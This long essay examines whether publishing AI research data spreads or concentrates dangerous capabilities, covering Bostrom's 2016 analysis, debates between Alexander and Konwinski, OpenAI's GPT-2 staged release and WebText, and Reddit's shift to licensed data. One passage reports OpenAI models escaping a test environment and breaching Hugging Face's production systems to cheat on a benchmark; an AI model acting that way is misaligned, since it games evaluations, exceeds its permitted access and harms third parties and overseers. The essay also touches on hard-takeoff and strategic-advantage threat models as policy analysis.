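# Open research data and the concentration of dangerous AI capabilities

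## The two claims and the terms they rest on

Research data in artificial intelligence (AI) means the datasets, labels, model outputs, logs and test results that people produce or gather while building and studying AI systems, but not the models themselves. Companies, universities and non-profit groups publish some of this material, sell some and keep the rest private. People have argued about how much of it should be published since at least 2015, when OpenAI's founders promised to make their work available to everyone. The dispute is largely about who ends up with the most capable systems and who gets to check that they are safe.

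Two claims about sharing research data can both be true of the same dataset. One side claims that sharing lets more people do safety research and weakens monopolies, because outsiders who have the same data as a company can look for faults in its models, repeat its experiments and build competing products. The other side claims that sharing makes AI systems more capable, and may help the leading organisations most because they are best placed to use the data.

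By August 2026 more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. The signatories argue that competition prevents the gains from AI from being concentrated in a few hands and that models get safer when more people can examine them. They also ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets. Fully open models include the training data and code as well as the parameters, but open-weight models need not.

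Most of the public debate is about model weights, and its arguments apply only partly to data. Unlike a downloaded model, which can be used the same day, a dataset has no effect until someone trains or tests a model with it.

### Where data enters the making of a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent advances in AI to larger and better datasets, as well as more computing power and better algorithms, according to a summary by Inside Privacy, a legal blog.

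A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, with a program that uses them to predict how a piece of text continues. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next word throughout a huge body of text, the pretraining corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters so that the predictions would have been slightly better. Nobody writes rules of grammar or chemistry into the model. If the model learns any of these rules, it does so because they help predict the next word.

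Post-training comes next and uses much smaller datasets to teach the model to follow instructions, reason or refuse. Some of these datasets contain sample instructions with good answers. Preference data record which of two model answers a person judged better, and developers use them to steer the model towards the kind of answer people choose. Reasoning traces are the written intermediate steps a model produces before its answer, and a developer can train another model on them. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it takes on some of the other's abilities. These datasets matter more than their size suggests. *AI Safety* (2026), a blog post that reproduces findings from the report by Bengio and colleagues, reports that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training.

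Researchers then test the model by asking it questions with known answers, or by giving it tasks and keeping the logs. Test data improve a model only indirectly. Developers can use them to measure a weakness and then work on it, and published test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models.

Using the data at any stage also requires other resources, which this report calls complementary inputs. The main one is compute, the processing power used to train and run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. Others are skilled staff and customers whose payments cover the costs. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. A frontier developer is an organisation that builds models at or near the highest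 capability of the time. It can turn an archive of text into a better product, whereas a graduate student with the same archive can study it or train a small model.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, use this difference to dispute the view, held by advocates of open data, that making private information public reduces concentration. They argue that public information empowers each actor according to a coefficient, the actor's ability to exploit it, which is probably closely tied to capital. They expect AI to strengthen this tie because, once everyone has tools that can digest the whole public record, reading it will no longer be the hard part, and the advantage will pass to those with the money to act on it.

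If a dataset adds 10 units of capability for a rich developer and 2 for a poor one, publishing it widens the gap between them by 8. But if the rich developer had already scraped or bought the same data, only the poor developer gains, and the gap narrows by 2. So the argument works only where the rich developer gains something it did not already have. Vincent and colleagues do not measure how often that happens in their position paper.

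Their own remedy is a third option between private and public data, in which trusted bodies hold data on behalf of the people who produced it and negotiate how it is used. A related arrangement in AI research is structured access, in which an organisation lets chosen outsiders study a model or its data under set conditions instead of publishing it.

### Concentration and diffusion

Capability concentration means that one or a few organisations hold AI systems far more powerful than anyone else's. Capability diffusion is the spread of a given AI ability to more organisations or people. Writers on AI risk worry about both, often together, but a policy that helps with one can make the other worse.

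People who worry about concentration fear domination. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes advantages in data and compute that reinforce themselves until a handful of corporations control systems people need to take part in society. The extreme case is what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow, for example, cyberattacks that completely disable a rival's ability to retaliate.

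The worry about diffusion is how many people can do a particular harmful thing, regardless of who is strongest. Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning it is useful both for protection or benefit and for harm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that biology may favour the attacker, because a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years even if all went well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, includes the forecast that, under present policies, the spread of open models will help capability advance faster than testing and governance.

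Suppose the leading developer publishes a large set of reasoning traces on molecular biology, and ten smaller companies train on them and catch up by several months. The leader's advantage shrinks, so concentration falls. But ten more organisations now have models that can advise on growing a virus, and if even one of them leaves out the safeguards, that advice becomes easier to get. If the leader had kept the traces private, concentration would be higher and fewer organisations would have such models.

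*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that "neither pattern is automatically safe". The outcome depends on whether anyone can hold the owners to account and contest their decisions. Closed development also has accidents. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in an attempt to cheat on a benchmark. In the same article, Nvidia replied to critics of open weights that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". That is true, but it doesn't settle whether those risks are larger in open systems.

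### Measuring concentration

One way to measure concentration is to count the frontier developers. The count is easy to understand but depends heavily on the cut-off, because a cut-off slightly below the best model includes many more developers than one at the top.

A lag measured in months is more informative. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In the blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander estimates the lag at about six months and says it has held steady for several years. But the advantage that a given lag confers can change over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth is faster than exponential, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone is moving along the same curve. Suppose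 output equals one divided by the years left until the curve goes vertical. When the leader has ten years left, it has 1.1 times the output of a follower one year behind. When the leader has one year left, it has twice the follower's output. Under exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant.

Economists measure concentration by market share. Competition authorities square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares, so four equal firms score 2,500, while one firm with 70 per cent and three with 10 per cent each score 5,200. This score measures how customers are divided among firms, so it misses any system that a company builds but does not sell. Amodei's worry about repression includes dangerous systems that their owners develop privately and keep secret, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*.

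Whether open data increases concentration can even depend on the measure. In the toy dataset example, if the rich developer starts at 100 and the poor one at 10, publication takes them to 110 and 12. The gap grows from 90 to 98, but the ratio falls from 10 to about 9.2. Anyone who says that open data "increases concentration" therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

### Bostrom's analysis of 2016

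The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its first careful treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He uses "openness" mostly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, and he judges it by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good.

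He first argues that openness makes developers more equal. If they all have the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them will be close to the lead when one builds the first superintelligent system.

In a race that close, the leader can't pause without losing the lead. Bostrom imagines a control mechanism that needs six more months of work after the rest of the system is finished. A developer two years ahead can complete that work and stay in front, but one only two months ahead can't. The more rivals there are close behind, the more likely it is that at least one will go on without the safeguard. The same holds for safety measures that reduce performance. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it and stay ahead. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from OpenAI's early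 years, argued that DeepMind had enough of a lead to take its time, and that OpenAI was reducing that time by becoming a credible competitor and publishing its results.

A tight race helps with the political problem by making it less likely that one developer grows strong enough to monopolise the benefits. This was Elon Musk's stated reason for backing OpenAI.

Openness also shifts the advantage to whoever has compute. Bostrom sees some benefit in this, because compute is fairly widely spread across countries, money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent, whereas one small group may make an algorithmic breakthrough by luck. The distribution of power after advanced AI would then be closer to what it was before. He is less sure about data. In a footnote, he calls that case "harder to assess" because it depends on which data matter most when advanced AI is developed.

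Bostrom illustrates a complication with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. In it, an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. A group of *n* researchers working for *y* years has a chance *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) of finding any one idea, and *q* to the power *k* of finding them all. With *ry* = 0.1 and *k* = 5 (illustrative values, not Bostrom's), a lone researcher succeeds about once in 130,000 tries and a group of ten about once in ten. Ten times the people have roughly 13,000 times the chance. If everyone publishes until the whole field shares four of the ideas, the group of ten is only 6.6 times as likely as a lone researcher to find the fifth. Openness therefore reduces the advantage that big organisations have under secrecy, because a small one can succeed by finding only the last idea. If the bottleneck turns out to be an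 idea and the hardware is already available, openness could make capture by a small group more likely, the reverse of what Musk hoped.

Bostrom thinks the tighter race is bad, at least for someone who wants to minimise the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. It hurts control, and it leaves more independent actors to coordinate if some technology, such as a cheap engineered microorganism, turns out to favour attack over defence. The second reason is the danger of diffusion, though people usually cite the paper on racing.

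Bostrom sets wider engagement on the other side. Secrecy keeps outsiders from making a system safer and from making it more effective, but he offers two reasons why these effects may not cancel out. First, people can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, which are tested all the time, so outside scrutiny is worth more for safety. Second, safety is a public good, so outsiders may give it a larger share of their effort than a company would. Anyone who defends open data on safety grounds therefore needs to show that the data draws in more safety work *relative to* capability work, and a list of good safety papers does not show that.

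He also considers each kind of openness separately. He finds openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good, at least if it doesn't spill over too much" into other kinds. He discusses datasets in a footnote, where he compares sharing them to sharing science and code, with the added complication of privacy. He notes that many datasets matter mainly to one application and are of little use for general research, for which many alternatives may serve equally well.

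That was a fair description of many datasets in 2016. A collection of labelled street scenes helps people who build self-driving cars and hardly anyone else. General-purpose text models changed this, because a single corpus can now train one model that translates, writes code and answers medical questions. Such a corpus has become an input to the general research that Bostrom thought most datasets would not affect. His point about alternatives has held up better, since one large collection of web text can often replace another. How easily a particular collection can be replaced is an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case.

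### Alexander against Konwinski

Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers did not all agree with Bostrom, and thought that the many people who feared concentrated power over AI were right to fear it.

*Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex in December 2015, argues bluntly against openness. Alexander imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing is slow, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start out even. The hope is that the best researchers will join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he has learned while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on an AI immediately, so the least careful developer determines how soon AI is switched on.

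Alexander grants that if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, openness stops anyone from gaining too much power by being the only one to have it. He thinks openness fails in the case that matters most, a "hard takeoff", where a system goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human beings in about a month, leaving no time for many owners to balance one another. He considers monopoly a mild danger compared with extinction, because governments break up monopolies, Apple and Google overtook Microsoft, and the world did not end during the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

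Bill Hibbard (2016) replied within three months, in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. If so, Dr. Amoral would need much more than the download.

Ten years on, Alexander has given up that part of his argument. In the 2026 essay, he writes that he and the other early critics did not yet know about compute, training or scaling, and assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak. Instead, people who download an open-weight model can use it but cannot improve on it the way a frontier developer can. He now calls himself neutral on open weights. If the closed models are well aligned, their six-month lead gives the world time to prepare for a dangerous open one. He worries more about criminal use. He expects it to grow in steps, with a first serious attack that frightens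 governments into acting before anything worse can follow, and he would rather save political effort until then. He admits that this could go wrong with biological weapons, because attempts are rare and AI improves fast, so the first attack might already be a large one. Another problem with waiting is that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every existing copy in place.

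Konwinski, writing in July 2026, accepts that cyberattacks and biological weapons are real dangers but objects to the usual response. He argues that, in the name of safety, a few private companies are coming to decide who may work at the frontier and on what. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism, but it bothers Konwinski that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. He writes that "safety is error correction", and argues that medicine and aviation became safe because capable people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

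The aviation comparison holds only if investigators survive the first crash to study it, and in Alexander's hard takeoff scenario they would not. Konwinski's argument is stronger if systems improve in stages that outsiders can examine. But he asks for a research commons with frontier-scale compute, access to the best models, leading researchers and public money, and he concedes that even this would not match the budgets of the largest companies. If open data were enough to break up concentration, the commons would not need most of these resources. He and Vincent and colleagues agree on what makes data powerful.

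### Four questions for every case

Whether a given data release did good or harm depends on facts that none of these writers could settle in general. Four of these facts matter most.

1. Who could already get the data? If the frontier developers had it anyway, or had something just as good, publication mainly helps their followers and outside researchers.
2. Who has the complementary inputs? A dataset that takes a billion-dollar training run to exploit helps different people from one that a university group can use in a week.
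3. Does it help safety work more than capability work? Safety research often makes models better in general as a side effect, which people in the field call a capabilities externality, so the label on a dataset does not settle the matter.
4. Can the release be undone? Of model weights, Amodei wrote that once released "they cannot be withdrawn", in the words that eWeek quotes, and the signatories of the Microsoft letter concede as much. Published data is no different. Its owner can take down the file, but not the copies, and not what other people's models have already learned from them. Under structured access, the owner can at least refuse the next request.

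## OpenAI's founding promise, Reddit's data and GPT-2, 2015–2019

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. It did not require researchers to publish, and it did not list datasets among the things they would be encouraged to release.

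Press accounts made the promise sound firmer. The journalist Steven Levy, introducing his interview with the founders, wrote that OpenAI "vows to make its results public" (quoted by the blogger pbokelly, 2015, in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers*). Fortune (2015) presented the venture as a reaction to companies that often publish their research but let commercial interests guide it. According to *OpenAI* (2015), a blog post about the launch, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Sheffield, stressed in the Guardian that the field needed open data as well as open algorithms.

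### The case for spreading AI, and its private limits

Musk argued for openness as a way to spread power. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* reprints his statement that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small group could have it alone. Altman made the same case using the film villain Dr. Evil. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that most humans are good and together they contain Dr. Evil, so many AIs would probably "work to stop the occasional bad actors". But if Dr. Evil got the only overwhelmingly powerful AI, Altman argued, nothing could counteract him.

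Gizmodo replied that this was the old argument about a good guy with a gun stopping a bad guy with a gun. That objection is strong where attack is easier than defence, as it may be with engineered viruses. Altman's argument is stronger when the danger is a single dominant system, since rivals of similar strength would limit what its owner could do. But building such rivals takes more than published papers. In their interviews with Levy and Wired, the founders also talked about Y Combinator companies sharing data with the project, whereas the public promise was about what OpenAI itself would share.

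Altman had planned an exception before the launch. In an email to Musk on 20 November 2015, he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal fight with Musk.

Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wanted a broader exception. In a 2016 email, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), he considered what would happen if AI improved suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one. He argued that publishing everything would then make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Everyone should benefit from the finished technology, he wrote, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that until then sharing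 everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes".

Scott Alexander had published much the same argument in December 2015, but his reckless developer needed only a download. Sutskever assumed a developer who already owned the hardware, so the objection that a download is useless without computers does not apply to his argument. However, few people had hardware on that scale, so few could misuse what OpenAI published. Sutskever's remark about recruitment is harder to reconcile with the launch announcement. Publishing helped a small non-profit hire scientists, but he expected that reason for publishing to lapse, and the announcement had not mentioned a time limit.

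### Reddit's comments

Y Combinator had backed Reddit, the discussion site that Alexis Ohanian founded with Steve Huffman. Slashdot's *Reddit Cofounder Had a Bad Feeling About Giving Data To Sam Altman* (2025) recounts a disagreement over the site's data that Ohanian described on the podcast *Brew Markets*. Ohanian said that some time between 2015 and 2016, Altman, who had recently helped Reddit raise $50 million, asked the company to let him "aggressively scrape" the site, meaning copy its content in bulk with software. Ohanian felt that Reddit should refuse, but he argued the point with Huffman and lost. He also credited Altman with understanding the value of Reddit's data before anyone else, including its founders, according to Business Insider extracts in Briefly's *'I really felt in my bones' Reddit shouldn't hand over data*. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request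 for comment.

This is Ohanian's recollection, some ten years later, of an argument he lost to Huffman, with whom he had since fallen out. Fortune (2024) traces the falling-out to a dispute over offensive comments on the site and notes that the two founders also disagree about who brought Huffman back as chief executive in 2015. Ohanian said he had pushed for it, while Huffman credits Altman, who then sat on Reddit's board. If Ohanian's recollection of the argument is right, Altman was asking for Reddit's data for his own project while he was a director of the company. It is less clear what he gained from getting permission. Anyone could read Reddit's pages, so permission may have affected the speed and legality of the copying more than whether OpenAI could do it at all. The two companies did not sign a formal licence until 2024.

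By August 2016, Nvidia had given OpenAI its first DGX-1, a desktop-sized computer that sold for $129,000 and did the work of about 250 servers. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk's OpenAI will teach machines to talk using Reddit* (2016), OpenAI would use it to process nearly 2 billion Reddit comments in months instead of years. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher, explained that such data could train a chatbot that learns how language works and how people interact. In TechRadar's *Can this computer find intelligence on Reddit?* (2016), he says that if the team had been training on "say, a month" of Reddit conversations, it could now train on entire years.

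Karpathy's words suggest that some training on Reddit comments had already begun, though "say" could also introduce a hypothetical example. Fortune (2016) wrote that neither OpenAI nor Nvidia had explained exactly what the machine was for. Engadget and TechRadar both drew on MIT Technology Review, so they are not independent sources. These reports establish that OpenAI's staff intended to train on Reddit comments at a large scale, but not that Altman's request had anything to do with how OpenAI got the comments.

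Sutskever told the press that month that the team would get much better results by increasing the size of the model, without writing any new code. His comment matters more for the question of who benefits from data because, with the data and code held fixed, the gain would come from the computing power used to train a larger model.

### From ideas to hardware

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that huge clusters of computers were worth having but "play a less important role". By June 2017 he had changed his view, writing that 95 per cent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly.

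The emails that OpenAI published explain the change. For years, a large cluster had let Google run many experiments at once, but it couldn't make any single experiment much bigger, so a university lab with one good idea could compete. Then several groups worked out how to run one experiment on hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. That experiment could be a hundred times larger than one a single machine could run in a similar time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

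In July 2017 he proposed that OpenAI go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a capital cost of up to $12 million, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought advanced AI might need up to $10 billion in hardware. OpenAI chose which emails to publish in a dispute about money, so they are not a neutral sample. Still, it had little reason to invent a plan to get far ahead on hardware, which is hard to reconcile with its founding wish for even distribution. In Bostrom's terms, the bottleneck had moved from ideas to computers, which can't be shared by publishing.

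### How OpenAI built WebText

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described the pretraining corpus, WebText, in a footnote.

The team wanted text that was varied but worth reading. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, was varied, but OpenAI judged its quality to be lower. So the team used Reddit's users to filter pages, collecting links from Reddit to other websites and keeping those with at least 3 karma, a score that rises when users vote for a post and falls when they vote against it. That threshold was low, but it meant that a few people had found the page interesting or funny.

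The team started with about 45 million links, according to the technical paper on GPT-2. It extracted the text from the pages, removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest. It also removed Wikipedia articles, because many tests of language models use them and the model would already have seen them. This left about 8 million documents, averaging roughly 800 words each, for a total of 40 GB of text.

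WebText therefore consisted of other people's web pages, selected using links and scores from Reddit. The comments that Karpathy had discussed in 2016 were a different resource. Ohanian's story is often told as though Reddit had handed over the text behind OpenAI's later models, which was not the case for GPT-2.

The filter worked well. GPT-2 beat models trained on Wikipedia, news or books when OpenAI tested it on those same kinds of text. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 18.34 on one set of Wikipedia articles without training on that set, against a previous record of 39.14. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it got 63 per cent right against a previous best of 59, although people score above 95. It did much worse than specialised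 systems at translation and summarising, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

WebText was an early example of the general-purpose corpus that Bostrom's footnote on datasets had not allowed for.

### What OpenAI withheld and what it released

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, the training code and the dataset, and released a much smaller version of the model, the code for generating text from it and the technical paper. The announcement listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, helped write it.

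Those worries were all about the model. OpenAI gave no separate reason for withholding WebText, and a collection of public web pages is not dangerous to read. OpenAI most likely wanted to slow down anyone trying to train a copy of the model, but the footnote contained instructions for collecting the pages.

In May 2019 OpenAI moved to what it called staged release. It published a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger versions, with 762 million and 1.5 billion, with selected partners in AI and security. This sharing was an early form of structured access. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI defended publishing the 345-million version partly by arguing that many others could already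 train a similar model.

OpenAI also released a dataset of about 2 million text samples generated by GPT-2, along with a subset of WebText for comparison. For each of the four model sizes, it included about 250,000 samples from each of two generation methods. One method let the model pick any word in its vocabulary, and the other limited each choice to a short list of the most likely words.

The samples let researchers study the most worrying model's output, and train detectors on it, before they had the model itself. A detector learns to tell human from machine writing by training on labelled examples of both. Without the samples, outsiders could have generated machine text only from the small public models. OpenAI later found that larger models' text was harder to recognise, but that training on it made detectors more accurate and robust.

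OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's output but withheld the model. Few releases favour safety work over capability work so clearly. Someone could have trained a rival on the samples, but they would have made poor training data. The largest model's samples numbered about 500,000, roughly 6 per cent as many documents as WebText, and they carried all of GPT-2's mistakes.

### The students' copy

Several groups tried to rebuild GPT-2 from OpenAI's description. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University aged 23 and 24, published a full-size copy in August 2019, about six months after GPT-2 was announced. In *OpenGPT-2*, their own account of the work, they and their colleagues argue that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate, and that their copy showed they were not.

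Following the footnote, they took links with enough votes from a public archive of Reddit posts, discarded addresses that pointed to videos and other files without usable text, and left out Wikipedia. They then used software to extract the text, keep the English pages and remove near-duplicates. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, they also dropped any document shorter than 128 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. OpenAI had not published its filters, so they could not check whether theirs matched. They released the result as OpenWebText, which came to about 8 million documents and 38 GB, close to the size of the original.

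They adapted their training code from Grover, a text generator built by other researchers, and estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the tests they ran. Analytics India Magazine prints a sample that starts from a prompt attacking recycling and continues in fluent, indignant prose whose argument makes little sense. GPT-2 produced similar text at the time.

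The students told the magazine they wanted to show that such work did not require an elite lab full of money and PhDs. They had shown this only for people with access to $50,000 of computing, which is a lot for a student.

Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, had trained his own version of GPT-2 earlier, using a different method. In *Addendum*, a technical follow-up to his main post, he reports training it for about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips that was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, he announced on Twitter that he would publish the model in deliberate defiance of OpenAI. He decided against publishing after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere.

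### How the staged release ended

OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in August 2019 (it had counted the same model as 762 million in May). In its six-month update, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest model within a few months, but that misuse of the 774-million version or a partner's finding could change the plan. Neither did, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

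When it announced that final release, OpenAI reported that readers found the full model's text only marginally more credible than that of the version released in August. Its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output. OpenAI considered that rate too low to rely on alone and expected detection to get harder as models grew. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done it. It also called for better standards for studying bias.

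The lack of misuse may be due to OpenAI's caution, or GPT-2 may never have been good enough to be worth misusing. The second explanation probably accounts for more of it, because the 774-million-parameter version and the students' full-size copy had both been public since August. Three months is a short trial, though, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. It also acknowledged that motivated people could replicate language models without any release.

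### What withholding WebText achieved

WebText's raw material was on the open web, and the clever part, using Reddit votes as a filter, was in the footnote, so Google or Facebook could have rebuilt it easily. If OpenAI had published the corpus in February, the students would not have had to reconstruct it, and other academics would have had a common dataset to study six months sooner. The largest companies would have gained very little. On this evidence, withholding the data inconvenienced small groups more than large ones.

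Withholding WebText also made GPT-2 harder to examine. A researcher looking for the source of a bias in the model could search OpenWebText, but couldn't be sure that the pages they found had also been in WebText.

The need for compute was a real but low barrier in 2019, and it soon grew. In March of that year, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a company that could raise money from investors in return for capped profits. Its next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and no pair of students rebuilt it within six months, as had happened with GPT-2. Better methods and more staff also helped OpenAI build it, but people at OpenAI had already written in 2017 emails that they had to secure hardware and would need money to do so.

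Old models, by contrast, became very cheap to reproduce. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how Karpathy's code could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on eight modern GPUs, using a different public web corpus. The example shows how quickly computing costs stop being a barrier once a model is no longer at the frontier, and how little the particular corpus mattered. It is not evidence against OpenAI's decision to withhold the larger versions, because OpenAI had released the smallest one on the first day.

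One clear advantage of staged release over publishing everything in February was that a developer who starts with the smallest model can stop before releasing the next one. Staging would have had the same advantage for the WebText recipe, which OpenAI released all at once.

### Time and precedent

In February 2019 OpenAI wrote that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but that its release strategy would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. The strategy partly achieved this. Six months passed before a full-size copy was public, and in that time OpenAI's partners studied the large models and other researchers received the samples for work on detection. The delay probably had little value for a model as weak as GPT-2, but a similar delay might be very valuable for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

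Defenders of the staged release valued the precedent more than the months of delay. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, "you have to generate" the evidence. Another person in the same article thought that people would now see staged release as an option. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had already released Grover in stages, and Leahy's change of mind shows that even someone who had set out to break the norm could be persuaded to follow it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, approved of the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

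Five years later, Clark had doubts of his own and saw a big problem in using imagined future risks to justify present policy (Willison, 2024). He still stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor AI's effects more systematically.

Companies can cite the same precedent to justify caution or secrecy, and outsiders can't easily tell which one a company is practicing. Withholding WebText might have protected the public from spam, and it might also have protected OpenAI's lead. OpenAI's 2018 charter offers a partial test. In it, the company predicted that safety concerns would reduce its ordinary publishing and make sharing safety research more important. In 2019 OpenAI limited some of its ordinary publishing and shared some safety research.

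## How Reddit's archive went from free to licensed

Until 2023, anyone with a few terabytes of disk space could keep a copy of almost everything people had posted on Reddit. The copies came from Pushshift, an archive that the programmer Jason Baumgartner started in 2015. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) reports 651,778,198 submissions (the posts that open a discussion) and 5,601,331,385 comments, made in nearly 2.9 million communities between June 2005 and April 2019. The two Brown students who imitated OpenAI's WebText took their links from a public archive of this kind.

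Reddit's own application programming interface (API), which let other people's software request posts, returned at most 100 items per request and gave no summary statistics. Pushshift returned up to five times as many, searched the full text of old comments and answered 500 million requests a month. With it, a sociologist could chart four years of daily comment counts for a forum in seconds. Because Pushshift supplied these tools along with the data, it most helped people who had no engineers to build them.

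By late 2019, more than 100 peer-reviewed papers had used the archive. Researchers studied what happened to the rest of Reddit after the site banned offensive communities, what abusive behaviour looks like across forums, and whether users thought moderators' decisions were fair. Some used the archive to improve automated moderation. Little of this was research on the safety of AI systems, though work on software that recognises abuse comes close.

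Companies used the same files to train models. In 2020 Facebook researchers trained BlenderBot, a chatbot with up to 9.4 billion parameters, on Reddit comments from Pushshift. Two years later the company, by then called Meta, included Pushshift's Reddit data in the pretraining corpus of OPT-175B, a model built to match GPT-3 in size. Pushshift asked users only to cite it, whether they were doctoral students or one of the world's richest companies.

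Facebook and Twitter had cut back researchers' access after privacy scandals, and access increasingly depended on money, skills and connections. Baumgartner and colleagues called this the "post-API age". They listed Reddit among the sites that were still open, and it stayed open for another three years.

### The charges of 2023

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API, starting in July. Steve Huffman, the chief executive, told the New York Times that Reddit's data was valuable and that the company did not need to give it away to some of the largest companies in the world. The price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Non-commercial users could still make 100 requests a minute for free. In May Reddit cut off Pushshift, saying it had broken the API's terms. Reddit later restored Pushshift's access, but only as a tool for Reddit moderators.

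The price was far too low to stop a large company from downloading the archive. At 100 items per request, fetching all 6.25 billion items that Pushshift held in 2019 would take about 62.5 million requests and cost $15,000. Within the free rate limit, the same job would take about 14 months. The charge hurt the makers of apps for reading Reddit much more, because their software sends requests all day for every user. Christian Selig, who made the popular app Apollo, estimated his bill at about $20 million a year and shut the app down.

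Reddit's new API terms barred AI developers from training models on users' posts without the rights holders' permission. Huffman had complained about the largest companies, and it was these terms that forced them to negotiate.

Academics kept the free allowance, which is ample for a small study. They lost Pushshift's search and its ready-made monthly files, so a study covering all of Reddit again required someone who could build a system to collect the data. In 2024 Reddit began testing an application programme for researchers. This is a form of structured access, and Reddit chooses the researchers, which is awkward for anyone studying the company's own moderation.

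### The licences and the case for charging

Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing that month, Reddit put the total value of its data-licensing contracts at $203 million over two to three years. OpenAI signed a deal with Reddit in May 2024, and neither company published the price. Altman was by then a large shareholder in Reddit. By Alexis Ohanian's account, Altman had asked for the data about eight years earlier. OpenAI said that its chief operating officer led the deal and that its independent directors approved it.

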